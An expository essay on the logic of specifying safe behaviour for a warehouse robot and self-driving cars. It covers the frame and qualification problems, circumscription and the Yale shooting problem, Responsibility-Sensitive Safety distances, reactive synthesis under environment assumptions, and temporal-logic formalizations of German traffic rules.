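Readers assume that different names refer to different things. Suppose ana and ben were in aisle 4 at noon, and a light beam at its mouth registers that exactly one person has left since then and nobody has gone in. The operator wants to conclude that somebody is still there, so the robot must stay out. But these facts are also true if ana and ben are the same person, perhaps a worker with two badges, and then the aisle is empty. The conclusion follows only if the designer adds ana ≠ ben. Logicians call the general principle the unique names assumption. Stating that fifty workers are all different people takes 1,225 such inequalities, so designers usually adopt the assumption for all names at once.

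For aisle 5, the trouble is that the list doesn't place Ana or Ben there but doesn't exclude them either. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple fact is false if it neither appears on the list nor follows from it. This adds ¬In(ana,aisle5,noon) and ¬In(ben,aisle5,noon). The aisle could still contain an electrician whose name isn't in the records. Domain closure, the assumption that there are no objects besides the named ones, excludes the electrician:

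∀p (Person(p) → (p = ana ∨ p = ben))

It now follows that nobody is in aisle 5 at noon, so the robot can enter without breaking the aisle rule. This conclusion depends on both the closed-world assumption and domain closure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the closed-world assumption with a flight database. If the database lists no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, a query for one returns "no". That answer is reasonable because airlines decide which flights exist and publish them. The assumption is riskier for a list of where people are in a warehouse, because nobody decides their locations the way airlines decide flights, and riskier still if the list comes from a camera that can miss people.

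The designer must also choose which predicates to close. If the closed-world assumption covers Enters as well as In, and the list contains no Enters facts, the axioms entail that the robot enters nothing.

Closing a list also makes inference nonmonotonic, which means that adding a statement can remove a conclusion. This never happens in ordinary logic, because a new axiom can only reduce the number of interpretations that have to be checked. Under the closed-world assumption, adding In(ben,aisle5,noon) to the list removes the conclusion that aisle 5 is empty.

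### What an action leaves alone

The records describe noon, but the robot has to decide what to do later, after people have moved and it has moved pallets. The situation calculus describes such changes. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, follows the logician Raymond Reiter in treating a situation as a sequence of actions instead of a snapshot. S0 is the initial situation, before any action, and do(a,s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A fluent takes a situation as one of its arguments. Since a now stands for an action, k will stand for an aisle.

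Effect axioms describe what actions change:

In(p,k,do(walkin(p,k),s))
¬In(p,k,do(walkout(p,k),s))

As in the formulas below, each variable without a quantifier has an unwritten "for all" at the front. Now suppose that Ana walks into aisle 4 and the robot then lifts a pallet somewhere else:

S1 = do(walkin(ana,aisle4),S0)
S2 = do(pickup(pallet7),S1)

The effect axioms entail that Ana is in aisle 4 in S1. They entail nothing about where she is in S2, because no axiom connects lifting pallets with her location. The axioms allow an interpretation in which she is no longer in the aisle after the robot lifts the pallet, so the aisle rule doesn't yet keep the robot out.

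The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged. Lifting a pallet needs two of them for In:

In(p,k,s) → In(p,k,do(pickup(x),s))
¬In(p,k,s) → ¬In(p,k,do(pickup(x),s))

Each pair of an action and a fluent may need two frame axioms, one for when the fluent stays true and one for when it stays false. With 10 actions and 20 fluents, that makes up to 2 × 10 × 20 = 400 frame axioms, and an eleventh action could need another 40. This is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969. The designer must think of every frame axiom, and a program must then reason with all of them. Soutchanski adds that the designer would like to extend the theory by writing only the new effects.

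Still, writing out the frame axioms does solve the logical problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people have done so successfully for quite complex domains. The encyclopedia criticizes some philosophers for stretching the frame problem to cover all of common sense, which disconnects it from the technical difficulty.

One philosophical objection does apply to the technical difficulty, because what counts as "staying the same" depends on the choice of fluents. Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which in one version applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. If a designer lets grue persist by default, a green object can stay grue by turning blue on that date. The encyclopedia calls this case unrealistic, because designers choose a small set of sensible fluents. But a sensible set can cause a similar conflict. If Ana is walking along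 the main corridor, her position and velocity can't both stay the same, so the designer has to decide which to treat as persistent.

### Replacing 400 axioms with 20

Reiter found a way to generate the frame axioms from the effect axioms. His derivation, which Soutchanski sets out in full, begins by rewriting each effect axiom so that it covers all actions:

a = walkin(p,k) → In(p,k,do(a,s))
a = walkout(p,k) → ¬In(p,k,do(a,s))

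If several actions can make a fluent true, the designer joins them with "or". γ⁺ denotes the whole condition under which an action makes the fluent true, and γ⁻ denotes the condition under which an action makes it false. Here γ⁺ is a = walkin(p,k) and γ⁻ is a = walkout(p,k).

The designer then assumes that γ⁺ and γ⁻ list every cause of change. For In this gives two axioms:

(¬In(p,k,s) ∧ In(p,k,do(a,s))) → a = walkin(p,k)
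(In(p,k,s) ∧ ¬In(p,k,do(a,s))) → a = walkout(p,k)

An axiom can state that anyone who was outside an aisle and is now inside must have walked in, and that anyone who was inside and is now outside must have walked out. Andrew Haas proposed axioms of this type in 1987. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives an example in which a robot that stops holding an object must have put it down.

Combining these axioms with the effect axioms yields Reiter's successor state axiom. For any fluent F with arguments x, it has the form

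F(x,do(a,s)) ↔ γ⁺(x,a,s) ∨ (F(x,s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x,a,s))

where ↔ means "if and only if". In words, F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. To see why this follows, suppose F is true after the action. If it was false before, something made it true, so γ⁺ holds. If it was true before, γ⁻ can't hold, because then the action would have made it false. In the other direction, if γ⁺ holds, the effect axioms make F true. If F was true and γ⁻ doesn't hold, F can't have become false, since γ⁻ covers every way that could happen. The designer must also make sure that γ⁺ and γ⁻ never hold together, or the effect axioms contradict each other.

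The axiom for In is

In(p,k,do(a,s)) ↔ a = walkin(p,k) ∨ (In(p,k,s) ∧ a ≠ walkout(p,k))

Each fluent needs one such axiom, so 20 of them replace both the 400 frame axioms and the effect axioms. The designer also needs 10 axioms stating when each action is possible, and unique-names axioms stating which actions are distinct. If pickup(pallet7) and walkout(ana,aisle4) could be the same action, lifting the pallet could still remove Ana from the aisle. Ten actions form 45 pairs that must be declared distinct, and further axioms must state that two walkouts differ when they involve different people or aisles. The reduction also depends on each fluent having few causes, because otherwise γ⁺ and γ⁻ become very long.

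A program can now answer the question about Ana by working backwards, a procedure called regression. It replaces In(ana,aisle4,S2) with the right-hand side of the axiom. Since lifting a pallet is neither walking in nor walking out, the result reduces to In(ana,aisle4,S1). Applying the axiom again reduces this to a true statement, because the action leading to S1 was Ana walking in. The robot must therefore stay out of aisle 4 in S2.

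Regression still has to carry each fact back through each action, even if almost none of the actions affect it. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, therefore credits successor state axioms with solving only the representational part of the frame problem. The inferential part, computing what has stayed the same, was one reason for developing the fluent calculus.

The more serious limitation for a specification is the assumption that γ⁺ and γ⁻ are complete. Suppose workers sometimes leave aisle 4 by an emergency door that the designer forgot. The axioms then entail that they are still in the aisle until they walk out of the front, and the robot waits longer than it needs to. If the designer forgot that people can climb into aisle 5 through the shelving, the axioms entail that aisle 5 is still empty after somebody has climbed in. The effect axioms alone would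 entail nothing about aisle 5, but with the successor state axiom, the missing cause leads to a false conclusion that the robot may act on.

Soutchanski states that Reiter's approach solves the frame problem only "sometimes". The approach covers actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes, and have no specified duration. In a warehouse, people and robots move at the same time, so the designer has to extend the theory or pretend that they take turns. But the approach doesn't require domain closure, so a designer can start with the fact that somebody is in aisle 5 without having a name for that person.

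### Preconditions and indirect effects

The 10 axioms about when actions are possible raise another problem. A designer can easily list conditions that are necessary for the robot to enter an aisle:

Poss(enter(k),s) → (Charged(s) ∧ GateOpen(k,s))

From this a planner can deduce that the robot can't enter with a flat battery, but never that the robot can enter. That would require the arrow to point the other way too. But entry may also be impossible because a pallet has fallen across the gate, a wheel has jammed or somebody has unplugged the motor, and the list has no natural end. McCarthy called this the qualification problem and discussed it using the generalization that turning the ignition key starts a car. In the approach Soutchanski presents, the designer ignores the "minor" qualifications and replaces → with ↔, and so assumes that the listed conditions are sufficient.

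This assumption can affect safety. Suppose a designer proves that the robot never enters an occupied aisle because it brakes when it sees someone. If the braking axiom omits the condition that the floor is dry, the proof is still valid, but the robot can slide into the aisle on a wet floor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia criticizes the standard treatments for not distinguishing the ways actions can go wrong. Someone in Sydney can't attempt to board a plane in London, whereas someone with too little money in the bank can attempt a withdrawal and be refused. A robot with no brakes differs in a similar way from one whose brakes don't grip, and a recovery plan would have to treat the two differently.

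The indirect effects of actions also cause trouble, which is known as the ramification problem. Suppose Ben is sitting in a forklift when it drives into aisle 4. The direct effect is that the forklift is in the aisle, and the indirect effect is that Ben is too. But under the axiom above, Ben can only get into an aisle by walking. The axioms therefore entail that he isn't in aisle 4, so the aisle rule allows the robot to enter.

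The designer might add a general constraint that whoever is aboard a vehicle is in the same aisle as the vehicle. Then the axioms entail that Ben is in aisle 4 and that he isn't, so they are inconsistent. The constraint can't simply sit beside the successor state axiom. The designer has to build it into γ⁺:

a = walkin(p,k) ∨ ∃f (a = drive(f,k) ∧ Aboard(p,f,s))

The condition γ⁻ needs a similar addition for when the forklift drives out. Soutchanski assumes that the designer has worked out all the indirect effects and written them as explicit effects of actions, and calls this a strong assumption. It is manageable if the dependencies don't form loops, but hard to meet if one change can set off a chain of others, as when moving one pallet makes the stack next to it fall.

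### Minimising exceptions

In each of these cases the designer assumes that the listed exceptions are the only ones. McCarthy wanted a single method for expressing this assumption, and in *Circumscription* (1980) he formalized the jump from "these are the objects I can show to have the property" to "these are the only objects that have it".

McCarthy's best-known example is a puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, without cannibals ever outnumbering missionaries on either bank. Anyone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile away has misunderstood the puzzle. But nothing in its text excludes a bridge, and adding "there is no bridge" would still not rule out larger boats, ropes or helicopters.

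To circumscribe a predicate P is to keep only the interpretations in which P is true of as few things as the axioms permit. If A(P) is the conjunction of the axioms, the basic form is

A(P) ∧ ¬∃q (A(q) ∧ q < P)

Here q < P means that P is true of everything q is true of, and of at least one other thing. The formula therefore requires the axioms to hold for P and for no strictly smaller predicate. It quantifies over predicates, so it belongs to second-order logic. In more flexible versions, the designer also chooses which other symbols may vary while P shrinks.

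Circumscription can handle some lists that the closed-world assumption can't. Suppose the only record is that Ben is in aisle 6 or aisle 7. Neither alternative follows by itself, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. If the designer circumscribes In, there are two smallest cases, one with Ben in aisle 6 and one with him in aisle 7. Circumscription also excludes the case in which he is in both, which is possible if In means In2.

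McCarthy described the conclusions of circumscription as conjectures that the axioms include all the relevant facts. He suggested that a program could act on such a conclusion at once or first look for facts that might change it. A robot at the mouth of an aisle, for example, might look again before it enters.

McCarthy also applied circumscription to the frame problem. He treated fluents as objects, as the event calculus does, and introduced a predicate Ab, for "abnormal". Ab(f,a,s) means that something about doing action a in situation s makes fluent f stop holding. One axiom then takes the place of all the frame axioms for facts that stay true:

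(Holds(f,s) ∧ ¬Ab(f,a,s)) → Holds(f,do(a,s))

Circumscribing Ab makes abnormality as rare as possible, and McCarthy hoped that this would express the idea that facts persist unless something changes them.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested that hope on a very small story. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Besides McCarthy's axiom about persistence, the theory has three axioms, written here in the notation used above:

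Holds(alive,S0)
Holds(loaded,do(load,s))
Holds(loaded,s) → (Ab(alive,shoot,s) ∧ Holds(dead,do(shoot,s)))

Let S1 be the situation after loading, S2 the situation after waiting, and S3 the situation after shooting. Nothing in the axioms connects waiting with any change, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. Circumscribing Ab doesn't produce this conclusion, because there are two ways to make abnormality minimal:

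| | After loading (S1) | After waiting (S2) | After shooting (S3) | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | Ab(alive,shoot,S2) |
| Unintended | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive, not loaded | Ab(loaded,wait,S1) |

(The gun is still loaded after the intended shot because Hanks and McDermott wrote no axiom about firing emptying it.)

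In the unintended case, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot is harmless. No interpretation has fewer abnormalities than these two, because if there were none, the gun would stay loaded through the wait and the third axiom would make the shot abnormal. Neither of the two sets in the table contains the other, so circumscription keeps both cases. It yields only what is true in both, so all we can conclude about the end of the story is that the person is alive or dead.

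The same thing can happen in the warehouse if "loaded" becomes "Ana is in aisle 4", "shoot" becomes "the robot drives in", and the third axiom states that driving into an occupied aisle hurts somebody. Once Ana has entered the aisle, the plan "wait, then drive in" is obviously dangerous. A program that searches for a proof of harm finds none, because in one of the minimal cases Ana disappears from the aisle while the robot is waiting.

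Hanks and McDermott showed that, besides circumscription, the problem affects Reiter's default logic, which uses rules such as "conclude that f persists if that is consistent with everything else", and McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic. It also arises when they replace the situation calculus with a different representation of time.

They compare it with a standard example of conflicting defaults. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Nixon was both. Because the two rules conflict, a reasonable person draws no conclusion about Nixon, and it is right that the logic yields none. The shooting story has only one default rule, and everyone knows which outcome to expect. Its two possible outcomes come from applying that rule in different orders. Someone who assumes normality from the earliest situation forwards concludes that the person dies. Someone who starts with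 the shot and works backwards assumes that the person survives it, infers that the gun wasn't loaded, and has to conclude that it became unloaded during the wait.

### Repairs

Yoav Shoham's repair was to prefer the cases in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Unloading during the wait is an earlier abnormality than the death, so this preference excludes it. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that the designer can minimise Ab separately for each combination of fluent, action and situation, and give priority to earlier situations.

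Both get the shooting right, but a preference for late changes isn't always reasonable. Hanks and McDermott point out that if several years passed before the shot, one might well expect the gun to be unloaded. This preference can also mislead someone investigating the past. Suppose aisle 6 was empty at noon, the robot drove in at half past twelve, and somebody found Ben there at one, but nobody saw him go in. Assuming that changes happen as late as possible leads to the conclusion that Ben entered just before one and the robot didn't break the aisle rule, which the evidence doesn't support.

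Shanahan avoids the problem in the event calculus by dividing the theory before circumscribing it. One part contains the effects of actions, and another contains the events that happened. His version replaces waiting with a sneeze. When he minimises the effects without reference to the story, the only thing that can end a fluent is shooting a loaded gun, which ends "alive":

Terminates(a,f,t) ↔ (a = shoot ∧ f = alive ∧ HoldsAt(loaded,t))

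A sneeze therefore can't unload the gun. In McCarthy's version, an extra effect of waiting could be offset by preventing an abnormality later in the story, but here the effects are fixed before the story is added. Shanahan also needs to assume unique names, since otherwise sneezing and shooting could be the same action. He notes that in simple cases the result is close to Reiter's solution, and a successor state axiom for "loaded" gives the right answer by ordinary deduction. Other researchers minimise changes that have no cause, such as the unloading of the gun.

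The shooting problem cast doubt on the default rule that Reiter proposed in 1980, but years later work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it, according to Lifschitz in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. Rules in a logic program run only from their conditions to their conclusions, so the person's survival can't be used to infer that the gun was unloaded. The gun stays loaded unless some rule shows otherwise. Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, traces the idea to a rule in a 2001 program, the RCS/USA Advisor. Under that rule, a wire that carries a certain signal at one time step still carries it at the next unless the program can derive that it doesn't.

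Hanks and McDermott concluded that the nonmonotonic logics they examined were inherently unable to represent this type of reasoning, but later successes showed that this was too pessimistic. Their other conclusion, that the "real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion," has lasted better. Circumscription was originally attractive because one general principle was supposed to minimise the right things in every domain. The repairs instead work because somebody first decided what the right answer was and then found a criterion that produces it.

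If the designer minimises In, the warehouse robot presumes that an aisle is empty unless the axioms imply that somebody is there. The designer could instead introduce a predicate Clear, allow the robot to enter only aisles that are Clear, and minimise Clear. The robot then stays out of aisle 5 until something establishes that nobody is there. Both designs use the same records and method of circumscription, but the robot enters the aisle in the first and waits in the second. Logic can't settle which design is better, so the operator has to weigh the delay from an idle robot against the danger to an electrician in the aisle who is missing from the records.

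## Stating what the environment is assumed to do

Ana can break the stricter version of the aisle rule, which compares states instead of acts of entering, by walking in after the robot. For aisle 4 that version reads

G(robotin4 → ¬occupied4)

A robot required never to share an aisle with a person is certain to comply only if it never enters an aisle. If someone walks into the aisle where it is working, they share the aisle for a second or two, even if the robot reverses out as soon as it detects her. An operator who wants pallets delivered has to rely on the staff to stay out, and can then promise only that if nobody walks into an aisle while the robot is there, the robot and a person are never in the same aisle. Guarantees about machines that share their surroundings usually take this form, "if the environment does A, the system does G", or A → G. The environment is everything outside the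 system, including people, other vehicles and the floor.

Someone has to decide what goes into A before any proof begins. In *A Lot of Concepts*, McCarthy observes that scientists decide informally, in advance, which phenomena a formal theory will cover. Much of celestial mechanics uses Newtonian gravity and ignores the gas that escapes from a comet and the electromagnetic forces of the solar wind. Including them requires a new theory. McCarthy calls this a "bounded informatic situation" and adds that most AI formalisms work only in such situations. Mycin, an early medical expert system, covered diseases, symptoms and drugs, but not doctors or events in time. In everyday life, by contrast, nobody can list in advance which facts will turn out to be relevant.

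The designer proves things about a bounded version of the real warehouse. A written environment assumption states part of that boundary, so other people can dispute it. The guarantee depends just as much on assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as that the shelving will stay upright.

### A safe following distance

Self-driving cars provide a more detailed example. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car with traffic on all sides can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it, and it can only avoid such positions by staying in the parking lot. The paper's approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident. RSS formalizes the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when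 their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for the worst that others could physically do would never get anywhere, so RSS lets drivers make reasonable assumptions about how others will behave.

In the simplest case, two cars drive forwards in a single lane. The worst that can happen is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of at least

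d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. After responding, the rear car brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it starts braking, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop. The last term, the front car's stopping distance, is subtracted because it reduces the gap the rear car needs.

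RSS also defines a proper response. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must not accelerate at more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. They divide the drive into stretches that each start with a safe gap. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that no collisions occur in the direction of travel.

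The guarantee has the form A → G. If the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses (A), the rear car doesn't hit it (G).

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The terms are 15, 0.4, 124 and 56 m, so d is about 83 m. With b = 8 m/s², the third term is halved and d is about 21 m. The proof is valid for both values of b, and logic doesn't determine which is right. Although b describes the car's own braking, how hard the car can brake depends on its tyres and the road. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt may manage only half that in the wet, and if it is following at 21 m, it may hit the car in front.

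Choosing B carries a similar risk. If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 45 m instead of 56 m, and a car following at 21 m may run into it. The designer can reduce the risk by choosing a larger B. In the extreme case, the rear car treats every car ahead as stationary, which with b = 4 m/s² requires a gap of 139 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic can't flow normally under this assumption. They want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what each driver may assume about others.

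The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also assumes that b is smaller than B, but they state this condition neither in their definition of a safe distance nor in their result. The argument still works if the two are equal, but not if b is larger. Suppose a robotic car with b = 9 m/s² follows a truck with B = 6 m/s², and the other values stay the same. The formula gives d = 0, but the car needs at least 4.5 m. The formula compares where the vehicles stop, but these two are closest while both are still moving. This case is plausible because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a larger b for robotic cars.

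### Who chooses the numbers

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for such assumptions. According to IEEE's working group, the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users for a set of driving scenarios. IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, whose scope says developers must consider these assumptions when building safety-related models for automated driving systems.

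A companion document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to find values for the assumptions in a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and validate them by analysing how the safety model behaves with them. The working group states that following the recommended practice doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system. Developers who use the two documents have to consider what other drivers may do, but they still have to choose the values and defend them.

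The choice also affects who is blamed for a crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that generates dangerous manoeuvres by another vehicle and then assesses whether the tested car should have coped with them. It keeps the other vehicle's path fixed and replaces the tested car's response with that of a reference model. The researchers use three reference models, including RSS, to check whether their findings about responsibility depend on the model chosen.

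Changing a car's design can also change the numbers. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that offload driving functions to remote computers. Any network delay adds to ρ. In the example with b = 4 m/s², an extra tenth of a second adds about 5.5 m to the safe distance.

### Building a controller from a formula

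Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first designed a way of driving and then proved it safe. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm does both. The designer supplies a formula of temporal logic and divides its propositions into inputs and outputs. The algorithm treats the environment and the system as players in a game. At each step the environment sets the inputs and the system sets the outputs, and the system wins if the resulting infinite sequence makes the formula true.

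If the system can win whatever the inputs are, the algorithm returns a controller, a finite-state machine that fixes the outputs for each state and input. The controller is correct by construction, so nobody has to verify it against the formula. If the system can't always win, the algorithm reports that the specification is unrealizable, which means no system implements it. A formula can be unrealizable without being contradictory, because it may be true of many sequences even though no controller can ensure that one of them occurs.

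Take the original aisle rule for aisle 4 together with a duty to fetch pallets from it:

G(enter4 → ¬occupied4)
G(ordered → F enter4)

The inputs are occupied4 and ordered, and the output is enter4. A robot that never enters satisfies the aisle rule, and a robot that enters at every step satisfies the delivery duty. Together they are unrealizable. Suppose somebody orders a pallet at the first step and Ana stays in aisle 4 for ever. If the robot ever enters, it breaks the aisle rule, and if it never does, it breaks the delivery duty. No improvement to the robot can solve this, so the designer has to assume something about people:

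GF ¬occupied4 → (G(enter4 → ¬occupied4) ∧ G(ordered → F enter4))

GF ¬occupied4 means that however much time has passed, the aisle will be clear again at some later moment. With this assumption the specification is realizable, because the controller can wait until the aisle is clear and then enter if there is an outstanding order.

This solution works only if the robot sees who is in the aisle before it chooses its output for the same step. A real robot has to start moving on slightly old information. Ana could then step into the aisle each time the robot enters and leave again afterwards. The assumption would hold, yet every entry would break the aisle rule. The designer needs a further assumption:

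G((¬occupied4 ∧ X enter4) → X ¬occupied4)

In words, if the aisle is clear and the robot enters at the next step, nobody else enters at that step. Stating this assumption gives the operator an instruction for the staff and a reason to fit the robot with a warning light.

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) identifies incomplete assumptions as a common reason for unrealizable specifications and presents an algorithm that computes a missing assumption from the graph of the game. The algorithm first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible, then adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. These conditions roughly require that the environment not avoid those moves for ever. Finding a smallest set of fair moves is computationally hard, so the algorithm computes a set from which no single condition can be dropped.

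Chatterjee and colleagues want the assumption to constrain only the environment and to be as weak as possible. If it didn't have to be weak, an algorithm could make the warehouse specification realizable by adding the assumption that nobody ever orders a pallet. The operator can learn from a computed assumption how people must behave for the robot to meet its specification, but still has to find out whether they behave that way.

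### Winning by breaking the assumption

An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a system can satisfy A → G by making A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the team's owners a victory if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

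In the warehouse, suppose the robot can park across the mouth of an aisle, and let block4 be the output that makes it do so at aisle 4. The designer reasonably adds to A that nobody can leave while the robot is in the way:

G((occupied4 ∧ block4) → X occupied4)

If the robot blocks the aisle when Ana is inside and never moves, she can't get out. The aisle is never clear again, so GF ¬occupied4 is false and the whole implication is true, whether or not the robot delivers anything. Because the aisle rule is also on the right-hand side of the implication, the robot may even drive into the aisle with her, as long as it keeps the exit blocked. Standard synthesis doesn't distinguish this controller from one that lets her out, and could return either.

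One remedy is to take the aisle rule out of the implication:

G(enter4 → ¬occupied4) ∧ (A → G(ordered → F enter4))

The aisle rule now applies whatever people do. If the robot sees the aisle before it acts, it can always keep the rule by staying out. But if keeping the rule also depends on people, as when Ana steps in at the same moment, removing the rule from the implication makes the specification unrealizable.

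Researchers have also changed how synthesis interprets the implication. One stricter interpretation is used for GR(1), a restricted class of temporal formulas for which synthesis is efficient. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Trapping Ana violates only GF ¬occupied4, a liveness assumption, so the robot must still obey the aisle rule. However, it can avoid its deliveries, because they are a liveness guarantee. Bloem and colleagues demonstrate this gap with a system that has to grant requests. They assume that requests keep coming, but that nobody repeats a request before the system has granted it. If the system never grants anything, the environment cannot satisfy both assumptions. The stricter interpretation prevents this if the system must grant each request at the next step, but not if it only has to do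 so eventually.

A more direct remedy is to require that the system never prevent the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. The designer can test for this by running the synthesis algorithm with the roles swapped, to see whether the environment can make A true whatever the system does. Bloem and colleagues call this condition rather strong, but the warehouse specification meets it if the aisle starts empty, because people can make A true by never going into aisle 4. The specification fails the test if Ana starts inside the aisle, because the robot can then trap her. Checking such positions shows the designer that the robot needs another rule, G(occupied4 → ¬block4), which should go outside the implication. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes analyses that find unnecessary assumptions and the positions in the game from which a system can falsify safety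 assumptions.

Sometimes the environment breaks an assumption on its own. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that has to work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, A is false and the formula allows the system to serve none of them. It would be better to serve them slightly late, or to turn one away. In the warehouse, one visitor who ignores the warning light could likewise release the robot from its duties for good.

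Some synthesis methods therefore rank outcomes so that keeping the guarantees ranks above breaking them, even after A has failed. Others ensure that the system tolerates a limited number of violations if it has time to recover between them, or that small violations of the assumptions lead only to small violations of the guarantees. Bloem and colleagues conclude that every approach they reviewed has shortcomings. For example, methods that optimise for the worst case may still do only what the worst case requires when the environment cooperates.

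### Traffic law in temporal logic

Researchers can start from traffic law instead of inventing a specification for cars. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that RSS has no legal basis because it isn't based on national law. This criticism is fair if the aim is to show that a car drives legally, though RSS is presented as an interpretation of a general legal duty.

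The most detailed work concerns German motorways. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, started from the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then translated it into metric temporal logic, whose operators can carry time limits. They explain that traffic rules are usually vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. A formula needs definite values, and they chose the following:

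| Term | Value in the formulas |
|---|---|
| Congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | the same, at 30 km/h or less |
| Passing on the right at only "slightly higher speed" | less than 20 km/h faster |
| Impeding the traffic flow | at least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed |
| Braking abruptly on a clear road | harder than 2 m/s² |
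| Wide enough for an emergency lane | at least 7 m |

The paper's safe-distance rule makes an exception for other drivers' behaviour, giving a driver three seconds to restore the gap after a vehicle cuts in. It calculates the gap much as RSS does, but assumes that the rear car doesn't accelerate during the response time. With the paper's values of 0.3 s for the response time and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car, two cars travelling at 30 m/s need a gap of only about 11 m.

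Maierhofer and colleagues tested the formulas on several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 62.92% of the vehicles kept a safe distance throughout, even by this lenient standard, and 77.92% kept to the speed limit. Just 36.56% obeyed all the rules tested. Every vehicle satisfied the emergency-lane rule, but only because no congestion occurred.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, did similar work for dual carriageways, using recordings from Germany and China. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. Courts had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and the researchers used the same value for cars because they had no other. They also had to define overtaking. An earlier formalization required changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning, but a German court had ruled that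 passing is enough. In the recordings from both countries, about one lane change in four left an unsafe distance to the vehicle behind.

Esterle and colleagues also found a conflict in the law. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but when a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others merge in turn. The regulation doesn't list merging as an exception to the right of way, so the two rules contradict each other when both apply. Human drivers and courts can manage despite the contradiction, but a controller that is required to satisfy both formulas has no valid action in that situation.

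Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's formula requires a car at a stop sign to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the stop line. About 90% of the recorded vehicles satisfied it, but most of these never passed a stop sign. Many of the vehicles that violated it rolled slowly over the line or stopped just beyond it.

A court might accept a two-second stop or a shorter gap, so these figures don't measure how many drivers broke the law. They are more useful for judging assumptions about the environment. Gressenbuch and Althoff note in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* that predictions of where other vehicles will go rely largely on the assumption that their drivers obey the rules. When a driver doesn't, the prediction is invalid, and a car that relies on it can get into a critical situation. They therefore train neural networks to predict violations of the formulas. Only 37%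 of recorded vehicles obeyed every formula, so a planner shouldn't assume full compliance. The RSS assumption about the car ahead is much easier to defend because it allows for any braking up to B.

In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes actions for a car, and the system checks them against German traffic rules formalized in temporal logic. It doesn't rely on putting the rules in the prompt, because the model might interpret them ambiguously. The check excludes illegal actions only as far as its assumptions hold, including the reaction time assumed in its safe-distance rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, makes the same point about proof-based methods in general.

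*ScenicRules* (2026) deals with cases where a car can't satisfy every rule at once. It ranks the rules and gives each a weight. A drive's score is the sum of the weights of the rules the car breaks. In one example, a collision counts for 8 and driving too close to something on the right counts for 1. The ranking lets a car break a minor rule to avoid a collision, but somebody has to decide the order.

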